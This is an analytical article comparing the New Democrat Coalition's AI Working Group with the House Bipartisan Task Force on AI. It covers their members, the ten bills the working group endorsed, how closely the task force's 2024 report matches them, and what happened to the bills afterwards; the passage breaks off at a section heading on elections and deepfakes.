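# The New Democrat Coalition's AI Working Group and the House Bipartisan Task Force on AI

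## What were the two groups, and what had the New Democrats asked for?

The New Democrat Coalition is a caucus of centrist, pro-business Democrats in the United States House of Representatives. In August 2023 it set up an Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which spent the next year meeting experts, writing letters and endorsing bills. In February 2024 the House's two party leaders created a separate body, the Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, with twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, which delivered a long report that December. Five of the task force's Democrats had been on the working group's first membership list, and the two groups wanted some of the same things. It is harder to say whether the working group influenced the task force's recommendations, since politicians who study the same subject in the same year can arrive at the same ideas separately.

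### The coalition and its working group

The New Democrat Coalition says it was founded in 1997. On its *About Us* page from the 2019–20 Congress, it said it supported "pro-economic growth, pro-innovation, and fiscally responsible policies". It had about 99 members in spring 2024, a little under half of House Democrats. In the coalition's review of that year, its chair, Annie Kuster of New Hampshire, said she expected 110 in the next Congress. But Republicans held the House majority throughout 2023 and 2024, so the New Dems (as members call themselves) chaired no committees and could not bring a bill to a vote on their own.

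The coalition could still publicly endorse bills, and it regularly did so through endorsement slates, which are lists of its own members' bills. For 2023, the New Democrat Coalition (2023) counted 89 endorsed bills and 15 letters. Its slates that year included one of 44 farm bills and another of 21 health bills. Nine policy groups within the coalition, confusingly also called task forces, did much of this work, and the AI Working Group became the tenth group.

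The New Democrat Coalition announced the working group on 15 August 2023 in *New Dems Announce First Ever Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023). Derek Kilmer of Washington State, the coalition's vice chair for policy, became the group's chair. Its vice chairs were Don Beyer of Virginia, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, Sara Jacobs of California, Susie Lee of Nevada and Haley Stevens of Michigan. The announcement lists 23 founding members, including Kilmer. Six weeks later, in *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Holds Roundtable with Carnegie Mellon University* (2023), the coalition referred to a "24-Member Working Group" but did not name the additional member.

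Kilmer's group aimed to hold events to teach members and their staff about AI's benefits and risks, and to propose policies that Congress could enact. Teaching came first. At the end of 2023, the coalition still wrote of "eventually" proposing policies and said the whole effort was at an early stage.

Kilmer did have priorities from the start, though. In a CNBC interview that the coalition transcribed in *ICYMI* (2023), the reporter Emily Wilkins relayed that helping people know what AI had faked would be near the top of his list, and that the group would also look at protecting workers who might lose their jobs to AI. The group's two public letters covered these subjects, one in each letter.

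### A year of meetings and letters

The group met experts about once a month to discuss disinformation, AI governance, AI's effects on jobs, consumer safety and data privacy. In September 2023 it met faculty from Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center for Technology and Society. In December, according to the coalition's newsletter (New Democrat Coalition, 2023), officials from the US Digital Service and the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer discussed how the government was using AI. The coalition wanted these sessions to be "candid discussions", which is probably why its releases list the guests and topics but little else.

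On 8 November 2023 Kilmer led a letter about deceptive synthetic media to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney, Inflection AI, TikTok, Snap and X. Deceptive synthetic media is realistic content, often made or altered with AI, that someone uses to mislead people online. The coalition published the letter in *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Chair Leads Letter to Social Media* (2023). The signed copy from the New Democrat Coalition (2023) has 30 signatures, 18 of them from the founding roster, so the letter also had substantial support in the coalition outside the working group.

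Most of the letter consists of questions, five for AI developers and eight for social media platforms, nearly all with several parts. Among other things, the signatories asked whether developers required users to keep the disclosures that mark content as synthetic and penalized those who didn't, what rules the companies had for fakes about campaigns and elections, and how much of the deceptive material on the platforms came from generative AI. They were worried about the 2024 election and asked for answers by 8 December, but had no power to compel them. They did receive answers, and in July 2024 the coalition wrote that reviewing them had informed the group's approach, but it did not detail what the companies had said.

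The second letter went to the White House on 26 March 2024. In *New Dem AI Working Group Leads Letter on Biden Admin's Executive Order* (2024) the coalition reported that Stevens and Kilmer had led 38 members in writing to Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They supported the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the previous October (an executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress), and they pressed for three things as the administration carried it out:

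- a robust federal AI workforce;
- retraining for workers whose jobs AI would change;
- more diversity among the people who build AI systems.

The signatories cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would affect 40% of jobs worldwide and nearly 60% in advanced economies. They again phrased their requests as questions, mostly about how Prabhakar's office would work with the Labor Department, colleges, and employers in a given region. They also asked what the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared federal pool of computing power and data for researchers and students, could do for workforce training.

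### The ten bills

In May 2024 the working group endorsed ten bills in *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Endorses Legislation to Ensure Responsible Development*. A companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Bill Endorsements*, lists each bill's sponsor, committee and number of cosponsors (members who formally sign on to a colleague's bill).

| Bill | Lead New Dem | Subject | Cosponsors (Dem./Rep.) |
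|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act | Josh Harder | Study of ways to show that an AI system is trustworthy | 2 / 1 |
| Jobs of the Future Act | Darren Soto, Lisa Blunt Rochester | Report on AI and the workforce | 2 / 3 |
| Privacy Enhancing Technologies Research Act | Haley Stevens | Research on using data with less risk to privacy | 1 / 1 |
| CREATE AI Act | Don Beyer | Putting NAIRR into law | 47 / 8 |
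| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act | Brittany Pettersen | Task force on AI in financial services | 2 / 4 |
| Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act | Lisa Blunt Rochester | AI teaching in schools, colleges and communities | 2 / 2 |
| QUIET Act | Eric Sorensen | Disclosure of AI in robocalls and robotexts | 5 / 3 |
| Global Internet Freedom Act | Sara Jacobs | Internet freedom in the State Department's human rights reports | 1 / 1 |
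| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Chrissy Houlahan | Voluntary guidelines for election offices | 5 / 2 |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Derek Kilmer | Ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political ads | 1 / 1 |

The working group chose ten bills that coalition members had already introduced, rather than drafting its own program. It wanted each bill to have a New Dem in the lead and some Republican support, though four had only one Republican cosponsor. The CREATE AI Act had 55 cosponsors, while no other bill had more than eight. Members of the founding roster led six of the bills.

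A Democratic proposal that no Republican would sign could not get onto the slate. The slate therefore leaned toward measures that a bipartisan panel might also favor, and it was likely to resemble the task force's report in some ways even if nobody on the task force read the slate.

Most of the bills are also mild. Five would have an agency or a new panel conduct a study, write a report or draft voluntary guidelines. Two would support research, and one would fund teaching. The Hill's *New Democrat Coalition backs slate of AI bills* made the same distinction between bills that study AI or boost research and bills with "more direct requirements" on its use. Only two are clearly stricter. The QUIET Act would require callers to disclose when they are using AI to imitate a human and would raise penalties for fraud by impersonation, and Kilmer's election bill would ban a category of content. None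 of the ten would create an AI regulator or require developers to test their models before release. One of them, the Global Internet Freedom Act, has no evident connection to AI in the coalition's summary.

Kilmer called the slate "only the first steps". The Hill noted that neither chamber had passed any AI bills at that point. The coalition issued only one other endorsement slate in 2024, on public safety, and no second AI slate followed.

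The group's last recorded activity was in July 2024, when Stevens led Jacobs and two other New Dems to the Maryland campus of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards and methods for testing AI. The coalition's release, *New Dems Visit National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2024), describes a fact-finding trip with talks on AI infrastructure, regulation and uses in manufacturing and medicine. Stevens said the trip had given the members "some great ideas", which the release does not list.

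### The House task force

By then the House's own AI panel was five months old. On 20 February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force in a joint statement (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). They asked it to explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and to consider what guardrails might be appropriate. It was to produce a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals", and to consult the committees of jurisdiction, the standing committees that handle each subject. Johnson and Jeffries each appointed twelve members, and the 24 came from 20 committees. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the co-chair.

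Obernolte said the task force's job was to build a regulatory framework "that then we can hang various pieces of legislation on". "The purpose of the task force is not education," he said at an event two weeks after its launch, MeriTalk reported. In his view, the House already had an AI caucus to educate members. The New Dems' working group had put education first and turned to legislation nine months later, when it backed individual bills without a regulatory framework.

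The task force delivered its report on 17 December 2024. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), the announcement from Jeffries' office, described the contents as "guiding principles and forward-looking recommendations". That description omitted the policy proposals promised in February. Lieu called the report "only the first step", nearly the same words Kilmer had used for the slate.

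The report is 273 pages long, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). Its 15 chapters cover topics ranging from data privacy and national security to agriculture and health care. It has 66 findings and 89 recommendations, although Obernolte and Lieu put the number of recommendations at 85 in their opening letter.

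Seven principles apply throughout. Lawmakers should first ask whether a problem is new with AI or whether existing law already covers it. They should promote innovation, protect people against AI's risks and harms, and help the government use AI. They should rely on sectoral regulation, which leaves AI rules to the existing regulator of each field, such as health or finance. They should move incrementally and keep humans at the center of AI policy.

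Obernolte had argued for two of these principles, the incremental and the sectoral, in March, before the task force had done much of its work. He predicted that Congress would do better with "a bunch of bills every year for the next 10 years" than with one huge act like Europe's, and he described a choice between creating a new AI bureaucracy and giving existing sectoral regulators the tools they need. So at least those two principles have an obvious source inside the task force.

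### What each group could actually do

Members of Congress often form caucuses and working groups. Eckman (2023), in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, counted 820 informal groups across both chambers in 2021–22 for the Congressional Research Service. Members can start one without passing a law or changing any House or party rule. Even a group that registers with the House has no legal identity or office space of its own, but its members can trade information, draw attention to a subject and vote together. The AI Working Group was a subdivision of such a group, the New Democrat Coalition, and its endorsement of a bill did not bind anyone, including the coalition's other members.

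The task force had higher status than the working group. The leaders of both parties had created it and chosen its members, so its recommendations went to the Speaker with both Republican and Democratic names on them. But it could not amend a bill or send one to the House floor, because the standing committees kept those powers. In February 2025 Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he wanted a select committee on AI to follow the task force, but that existing committees were pushing back, "feeling like we want to steal their jurisdiction away".

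Obernolte also told Axios that talks about what the task force would look like in 2025 were still under way. That same February, the New Dems reorganized, naming nine new working groups in *New Dems Lay Out Vision & Policy Platform for 119th Congress* (2025), including one for innovation and technology but none for AI alone.

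## Which New Democrats sat on the task force, and how could their agenda reach its report?

Seven of the task force's twelve Democrats belonged to the New Democrat Coalition, and five of those seven had been on the working group's founding roster. Three of the five (Beyer, Jacobs and Stevens) were also vice chairs of the working group.

| Democrat on the task force | Coalition member | On the founding roster |
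|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (co-chair) | No | No |
| Ami Bera | Yes | No |
| Don Beyer | Yes | Yes (vice chair) |
| Suzanne Bonamici | No | No |
| Yvette Clarke | No | No |
| Anna Eshoo | No | No |
| Bill Foster | Yes | No |
| Valerie Foushee | Yes | Yes |
| Sara Jacobs | Yes | Yes (vice chair) |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | No | No |
| Brittany Pettersen | Yes | Yes |
| Haley Stevens | Yes | Yes (vice chair) |

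The roster the New Democrat Coalition published in August 2023 confirms five of the seven as members. The evidence for Bera and Foster is an April 2024 list of coalition members. Lieu is not on that list, so neither of the task force's two leaders was a New Dem. The overlap with the working group might be six instead of five, because the coalition never named the 24th member it counted in September 2023.

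Half of the working group's leaders did not get seats on the task force: Kilmer, its chair, and two of the vice chairs, Susie Lee and Jeff Jackson. Kilmer had led the letter on deceptive media and sponsored one of the slate's two strict bills, so somebody else would have had to argue for those ideas in the task force's meetings.

The coalition had about 99 of the roughly 213 House Democrats (46%) and got seven of the twelve Democratic seats (58%), slightly more than its share. If Jeffries had chosen the twelve at random, seven or more would have been New Dems about 30% of the time. The 23 members of the founding roster were much more overrepresented. They made up about 11% of House Democrats but got five of the seats (42%). A random draw would usually have given them one or two, and it would have given them five or more less than once in 200 draws.

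### How Jeffries chose

At the launch, Speaker Mike Johnson said the members would "have AI expertise and represent the relevant committees of jurisdiction", according to his office. Jeffries likewise spoke of their experience and expertise across committees. Neither mentioned caucuses. Beyer's own announcement, printed in the Falls Church News-Press as *Beyer Appointed To Bipartisan Task Force On Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave the same two criteria. Every appointee had some background in AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024), and the committees with members on the task force included Science, Ways and Means, Judiciary and Appropriations.

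Committee seats alone could explain the appointments of two of the five people from the founding roster, Foushee and Stevens. Foushee was the senior Democrat on the Science Committee's investigations and oversight subcommittee, and Stevens was the senior Democrat on its research and technology subcommittee. *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024), which the Office of Valerie Foushee published the day after the launch, presented the two of them and Bonamici as the committee's contingent and did not mention the working group.

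The working group is hardly needed to explain Beyer's appointment, because he had many other qualifications. He had spent eight years on the Science Committee and was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning. He had also served on an earlier bipartisan AI group under Kevin McCarthy, Johnson's predecessor as Speaker, and was vice chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, a bipartisan body with no connection to the New Dems. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* that many of the task force's members belonged to that caucus, including Obernolte, Lieu and Eshoo.

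The simplest explanation for the overlap is that House members who cared about AI joined whatever AI group was available. In January 2025 Beyer told Federal News Network that all 24 members had asked for a place. A few months later, MeriTalk reported his estimate that about 30 House members "dive deep on AI". If the number is even close to that low, any two serious AI groups in the House will share members.

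The working group may still have helped a little, since six months of expert briefings could have made Foushee and Pettersen, both in their first terms, look better prepared for the job. But this is speculation, and nothing in Jeffries' statement suggests it.

### What a seat was worth

Seven New Dems sat on the task force, which gave them a direct way to put ideas to it. Beyer told Federal News Network that each of the 24 members could say which legislation Congress should pursue right away, and that the report reflected almost all of these priorities. His is the best available account of how a New Dem proposal could have reached the report. But it applies equally to the other 17 members, and it describes members putting forward their own priorities, with no caucus involved.

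For four of the slate's ten bills, the lead New Dem was on the task force:

- the CREATE AI Act, which Beyer co-led
- Stevens' bill on privacy research
- Pettersen's on financial scams
- Jacobs' on internet freedom

Eshoo, who sponsored the CREATE AI Act, was also on the task force but not in the coalition. All of these members could have raised their bills whether or not the working group had endorsed them. Ideas could also have traveled from the task force to the slate as easily as the other way, because the task force had been meeting for about two months when the slate came out in May 2024, and three task force members were helping to run the working group.

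Beyer tried to shape the task force's agenda. On 12 March 2024, hours before its first meeting, he described three goals of his own and said he hoped "they will at least influence" the group's, MeriTalk reported. He wanted to promote American innovation, fund the agencies that would do the government's AI work, and make the largest AI developers more open. On funding, he said that 60% of NIST's facilities did not meet federal standards for building conditions, and that the $10 million Congress had provided for NIST's new AI Safety Institute was "not nearly enough".

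However, Beyer's goals only partly matched the working group's. His main example of transparency was his AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would require developers of large models to publish certain information about those models. The working group left that bill off its slate two months later.

Any task force members who attended the coalition's discussions of AI could also have brought what they learned to the task force. About three weeks before the task force launched, NIST director Laurie Locascio came to the coalition's weekly lunch to discuss Biden's executive order on AI, according to a New Democrat Coalition newsletter. The next day, the working group met to talk about AI governance, regulation and research.

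But the task force soon had far more material to draw on. In mid-September Obernolte said it was about to hold its 16th hearing, and by the end it had consulted more than 100 experts through hearings and roundtables. It would therefore be very hard to trace a recommendation, for example on NIST funding, to one lunch.

### Everyone had to agree

According to MeriTalk, Obernolte told a Politico conference in September 2024 that he was seeking approval for the report from Johnson, Jeffries and "every single member of the task force". He was prepared to take until the end of the year to get it.

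Punchbowl News' *House AI draft report heading to task force members* reported that members would have "some time to review" the draft before Obernolte collected their feedback at a meeting. By December the draft had circulated and the members had met to finalize it, Axios reported. Lieu later thanked the staff for their work in creating the report, in the announcement from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries. Staff may therefore have settled much of the wording, but outsiders can see little of what they contributed.

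The task force adopted its recommendations unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. Under that rule, the New Dems' share of the seats (58% of the Democratic seats and 29% of all seats) mattered less. Any one of them could hold up a recommendation, but so could any of the twelve Republicans, or Ocasio-Cortez. A veto is much more useful for keeping ideas out of a report than for getting them in. A New Dem idea could survive only if nobody else objected strongly, and when 24 such different politicians will all accept an idea, several of them have usually thought of it already.

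Foster, a New Dem who was not on the working group's founding roster, may have influenced the report independently of the group's agenda. According to NOTUS, the report recommended an identity verification system as a defense against deepfakes. At the press conference, Foster argued for a secure digital ID like those in Europe and said the lack of one had contributed to between $60 billion and $120 billion in COVID fraud. None of the slate's ten bills would have created such a system. NOTUS does not establish that Foster was behind the recommendation.

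### Thirteen bills, then none

The most direct comparison of the two groups' agendas would set the slate beside a list of bills the task force endorsed. The task force seems to have had such a list, but it never published one.

The expected number of bills kept changing. Early in 2024 Beyer said the report would identify five to ten bills that Congress could and should pass that year, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In March he described the job as sorting through more than 200 AI bills to find the five or six that would make the biggest difference. In September Obernolte said the members had just discussed 13 bills that the task force was "considering getting behind". He thought all 13 could become law before the end of the year, and he put the CREATE AI Act at the top of the list.

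The report came out in December without the list. Axios reported that members had disagreed over language and that naming specific bills had turned out to be counterproductive. Obernolte said the members did not need to agree on every aspect of AI immediately and had "some runway" to work through the rest. Axios also reported that there was little incentive to finish any AI legislation in December because Republicans would take control in January.

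The omission may not have been complete. Shortly before the release, Eshoo told Axios that the report mentioned the CREATE AI Act throughout. The task force may have cut those mentions at the last minute, or Axios may have meant only that the final report did not recommend any bill by name.

New Dems did not lose out more than anyone else. Axios's list of bills missing from the report included the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to report assessments of bias to the Federal Trade Commission. Its sponsor, Yvette Clarke, was on the task force but not in the coalition. The list also included a bill on reporting AI incidents from Obernolte and Deborah Ross, a New Dem, and another sponsored by Obernolte and Lieu, the task force's chair and co-chair. Since even the chair and co-chair did not get their own bill into the report, the absence of New Dem bills is weak evidence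 that the coalition lacked influence.

In May 2025, however, Beyer said that all 24 task force members had endorsed 14 specific legislative proposals, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*. The article also described the report itself as endorsing over a dozen bills, which contradicts Axios.

There appears to be no public list of the 14 or of Obernolte's 13, but the numbers are close enough that both men were probably talking about roughly the same bills. The members may have agreed on the bills in private and then failed to agree on how to put them in the report, in which case Beyer and Axios would both be right. Nobody outside the task force can check this without the list.

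In interviews, Beyer mentioned three measures that were probably among the 14. The first is the CREATE AI Act, which he named as a task force recommendation. The second would make federal agencies and their contractors follow the best current AI standards from NIST, and the third would put the AI Safety Institute into law. He said all 24 members had backed both NIST measures. Of the three, only the CREATE AI Act was on the New Dems' slate.

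In September 2024, Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, brought nine AI bills before the committee. He said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup* that they "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". When Beyer discussed the task force's proposals in January 2025, he said that about eight of "these AI bills" had come out of that committee unanimously, so the committee's nine bills may have overlapped heavily with the task force's list. Again, only the CREATE AI Act was also on the slate. Members had introduced the other eight after the slate came out.

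In April 2026 Lieu and Obernolte combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals in the American Leadership in AI Act (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). They meant it to carry out many of the report's recommendations. It could well include most of the 14 proposals Beyer had in mind, but it is longer and, as MeriTalk noted in *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*, draws on bills from members across the House, so it can't be used to identify those 14.

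### Who took credit?

The AI section of the New Democrat Coalition's newsletter for the end of 2024 does not mention the task force, the seven New Dems who served on it, or its report. It lists the letter to the White House, the ten bills, meetings with experts and regulators, and the visit to NIST. If the working group had shaped the report, the coalition would have had good reason to say so. In the same newsletter, it told members that the Biden administration had adopted New Dem recommendations on housing and that federal agencies had incorporated its priorities on energy permitting.

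The newsletter came out late enough to include the report, since it also covers the deal that prevented a government shutdown just before the holidays. The coalition may have left the report out to be tactful. The task force belonged to the leaders of both parties, and claiming its work for a Democratic caucus could have annoyed Republicans whose votes the bills still needed. Even so, the newsletter could have mentioned the seven members without causing offense, so the omission is some evidence that the coalition didn't see the report as its own achievement.

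The same newsletter lists Jeffries, who chose the task force's Democrats, among the guests at the coalition's weekly lunches in 2024. It doesn't give the date he attended or the subject discussed.

Beyer was the member best placed to connect the two groups, but he did not do so when the report came out. Barnabi's *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations* quotes Beyer's statement, which praised the report's treatment of civil rights, transparency and digital literacy. He also welcomed the recommendation to put NAIRR into law, which he noted the CREATE AI Act would do. The working group appears only in the biographical note after the statement, in a list of his other AI posts.

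## Where did the report agree with the New Democrats' agenda?

The report overlapped most with the New Democrats' agenda on research, education and the workforce. Five of the slate's bills have some counterpart in the report, as do the three requests in the working group's March 2024 letter to the White House. The agreement is often loose because a bill has to assign a task to a specific agency, while many of the report's recommendations are only for Congress to support, explore or understand something.

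| New Dem proposal | Nearest recommendation in the report | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Put NAIRR into law | Same measure, by Beyer's account |
| Privacy Enhancing Technologies Research Act | Explore ways to open up data while protecting privacy | Same aim, weaker means |
| Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act | Promote AI literacy across the country | Same aim, weaker means |
| Jobs of the Future Act | Build a full picture of the AI workforce | Same aim in part, weaker means |
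| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act | Help financial regulators learn more about AI | Same topic only |
| Letter: federal AI workforce | Open more routes into federal service for AI talent | Same aim |
| Letter: retraining | Evaluate existing workforce programs | Same aim, weaker means |
| Letter: diversity | Broaden the routes into AI work for all Americans | Same aim in part, weaker means |

### The CREATE AI Act

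The CREATE AI Act is the best candidate for a full match. It would write the NAIRR pilot into law, so the program would no longer depend on agencies choosing to continue it, though Congress would still have to fund it each year. The New Democrat Coalition says NAIRR would be free or cheap to use and would serve as a testbed for trustworthy AI practices.

The evidence that the report agreed with the agenda is Beyer's statement on it, which used the words "recommends codifying", as the Augusta Free Press reported. Beyer knew what the task force's members had agreed to, but as the lead New Democrat on the bill he also had reason to read the report generously. Codifying the pilot would mean creating a permanent program in law, which goes further than praising the pilot or wanting more computing power for universities.

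Obernolte's actions support Beyer's reading. The bill was first on his list of 13 in September 2024, and his 2026 package with Lieu also covers shared research resources.

But even a perfect match here would reveal little about the New Dems, because the idea is older than their working group. Congress ordered a study of a national AI research resource in a 2020 law, and the federal panel that did it published its plan in January 2023. That July, a few weeks before the coalition announced the working group, Anna Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act with Beyer, Obernolte and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican.

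All but McCaul later sat on the task force, so NAIRR would have had two powerful advocates there, Eshoo and Obernolte, even without the coalition's endorsement.

### The other four bills

Haley Stevens' privacy bill is the next closest match to the report. Privacy-enhancing technologies let organizations collect, share and use data with less risk of exposing the people it describes. The bill would have the National Science Foundation (NSF) fund basic research on these methods and help train more privacy professionals, who are in short supply nationally. It would also support standards and coordination across the government.

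The report's data privacy chapter recommends exploring ways to provide access to data in privacy-enhanced forms, including through research on privacy-enhancing technologies. The bill has a similar aim, but it would create a research program, while the report recommends that Congress look into the options.

Lisa Blunt Rochester's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act would amend the Digital Equity Act, a part of the 2021 infrastructure law that funds efforts to help more people get online and use digital tools. The bill would make AI literacy an official part of digital literacy and let schools, colleges and community institutions compete for grants to teach it. The report also recommends promoting AI literacy nationwide and giving teachers training and resources. Sharing that goal does not amount to endorsing the grants, which are the bill's main provision.

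The Jobs of the Future Act matches the task force's recommendations less closely than it appears to. Darren Soto and Blunt Rochester wanted the Labor Department and NSF to work with public and private groups on a report about the growth of AI and its effects on American workers. The task force's nearest recommendation is about understanding the *AI workforce*, meaning the people who have or need AI skills. A study of that group could leave out a truck dispatcher whose job AI might eliminate, although such workers are central to the report the bill called for.

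Brittany Pettersen's Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act is the weakest match of the five because the bill and the report both deal with AI in finance but propose different things. The bill would set up a task force to study AI in financial services, including its benefits for banks and its risks to the security of customers' accounts, and to report to Congress. Despite its name, it would not ban anything. The report's financial services chapter focuses more on helping firms adopt AI responsibly, building up regulators' expertise and keeping existing consumer protections in place. Pettersen also sat on the House task force, but its recommendations apparently did not include her proposal.

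### Hiring, retraining and diversity

The report agreed with the March 2024 letter somewhat more than with most of the bills, perhaps because the letter's requests were so broad. Its signatories wanted a robust federal AI workforce. The report's chapter on government use of AI also calls for understanding what AI skills the government needs and for different pathways into federal service. This overlap is unsurprising, since almost everyone who has studied the government's use of AI complains that agencies cannot hire enough people who understand it.

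On retraining, the letter focused on people whose jobs AI would change and included a question about what the White House would do for them. The report also supports workforce development, but its recommendations put more weight on training workers in AI skills and evaluating existing programs. The two approaches overlap, since a retrained worker may end up in an AI job, but the letter's approach would do more for a worker who needs a new career outside technology.

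The signatories also asked for more diversity among the people who build AI systems. The report's version of this was broader participation in science and AI education, and wider pathways into AI work "for all Americans". Democrats could read that as support for diversity, and Republicans as support for community colleges and apprenticeships. Because every member had to approve the report, wording that both parties could accept was probably the most the New Dems could get.

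The report also overlaps with the letter on a more specific point, regional partnerships. The letter asked how the White House would work with colleges and employers in particular regions, and the report recommends developing regional expertise through partnerships among government, universities and industry. But Congress had already included regional technology programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, so both groups could have drawn on that law.

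### Who else wanted these things?

The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) described the House report as "similar to the Senate AI Roadmap Report released in May". Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young wrote that roadmap and published it in the same month that the working group endorsed its slate.

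The Senate roadmap matches the slate on some of the same points as the House report, which came out seven months later. The roadmap is more explicit about NAIRR, since it names the CREATE AI Act and urges Congress to pass it. It also supports training and retraining for workers and suggests incentives for research on privacy-enhancing technologies.

The senators also knew about the CREATE AI Act independently of the New Dems. The New Democrat Coalition listed Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Cory Booker as the leaders of the Senate version, so three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap were recommending their own bill. The same few sponsors can explain why NAIRR appears in the roadmap, the slate and the House task force's priorities.

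Businesses also liked the report. Industry letters had asked Congress for similar things, and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said the report closely matched its own position. Business influence is hard to separate from New Dem influence because the coalition is pro-business and would often agree with the Chamber anyway. A general resemblance between the report and the New Dems' agenda proves little about their influence, since many other groups could also find their own views in the report.

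Better evidence would be an unusual detail that appears in both the New Dems' proposals and the report but not in the Senate roadmap, the industry letters or earlier laws. The five bills contain several such details. If the report had recommended paying for AI literacy through the Digital Equity Act's competitive grants, a joint study of jobs by the Labor Department and NSF, or a financial services task force with a mandate to look at account security, it would be reasonable to suspect that someone had drawn on Blunt Rochester's, Soto's or Pettersen's bill. The recommendations leave out those details. They share the bills' broad aim, but other groups shared it too.

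None of the five bills or the letter's requests matches the report in a way that is distinctive to the New Democrats. The CREATE AI Act is specific enough, but too many other people supported it.

A distinctive match with a bill would also leave it unclear who had influenced the report. Members introduced all five bills in 2023, before the House task force existed, and the CREATE AI Act, the privacy bill and the Jobs of the Future Act came before the working group too. The group endorsed the bills months after they were introduced. An unusual detail from Stevens' bill would be good evidence of Stevens' influence but only weak evidence of the working group's. The March letter is a better test of the group's influence because the group organized it, but its requests were too common to trace.

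### What happened to the bills?

The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act in September 2024, but the bill died when the Congress ended without a vote by the full House. Eshoo retired, and in March 2025 Obernolte reintroduced the bill with Beyer as H.R. 2385. The bill with the most cosponsors on the New Dems' slate now had a Republican lead sponsor. NAIRR also kept some support in the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lean and sustainable version of it.

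The next opportunity was Lieu and Obernolte's American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) of April 2026. Lieu's office described the package by theme in its announcement, without naming the bills inside it, but the themes and the committees that received the package give a fair idea of how the five bills fared.

The package almost certainly includes the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The announcement promises wider access to "shared research resources", and PolicyRisk's *American Leadership in AI Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, puts NAIRR at the center of the package. LegiPlex's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists the CREATE AI Act of 2025 only as "related", so the wording of the two bills may differ.

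The package also supports continuing research on AI's effects on the labor market, which is the subject of Soto and Blunt Rochester's Jobs of the Future Act. On this point, the package is closer to their proposal than the report's recommendation was. Their text may not be in the package, though, because several members had bills on AI and jobs by 2026.

The evidence for the literacy and privacy bills is weaker. The Office of Ted Lieu mentions education and training to develop AI talent, a narrower goal than teaching the public to understand AI. Its list of objectives includes nothing specifically on privacy research. Either bill could still have contributed a few provisions.

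Pettersen's bill is probably not in Lieu and Obernolte's package. The slate listed her bill under the Financial Services Committee, which would normally receive a bill that set up a task force on banks and AI. GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the package to seven committees, and Financial Services was not one of them. The package does address AI-enabled fraud, but by increasing penalties, which is closer to the QUIET Act's approach than to Pettersen's study. She had reintroduced her bill separately in February 2025.

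Few of the people who connected the two groups have sponsored the package. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists five sponsors: Lieu, Obernolte, Josh Gottheimer, Deborah Ross and George Whitesides. Ross is a New Dem, but none of the seven New Dems from the task force is on the list. Beyer is absent even though the package would include his NAIRR proposal. He may have preferred to promote the standalone bill.

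In September 2026 LegiScan still listed the package as pending in the Science Committee. Obernolte had meanwhile started on a new proposal with Trahan. Their discussion draft of 2 June, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), began with the governance of frontier AI (the most advanced models), which none of the slate's ten bills had addressed. Any of these bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

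## Where did the report depart from it?

The slate's other five bills have much less in common with the report. Two have no counterpart in its recommendations, and two more share only a topic with it.

| New Dem proposal | Nearest thing in the report | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | General advice on deepfakes | Same topic only |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | None | Absent |
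| QUIET Act | Discussion of voice cloning and fraud | Same topic only |
| Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act | Support for AI standards and evaluations | Same aim, weaker means |
| Global Internet Freedom Act | None | Absent |

Both of the slate's strict bills, Kilmer's election ban and the QUIET Act, are in this table, as expected given that any task force member could block a recommendation. The five bills here also had fewer advocates on the task force. Jacobs was the only one of their lead sponsors who had a seat, while three other members, Beyer, Stevens and Pettersen, led bills that have some counterpart in the report. Ten bills are too few to show whether the power to block or the shortage of advocates mattered more.

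### Elections and deepfakes

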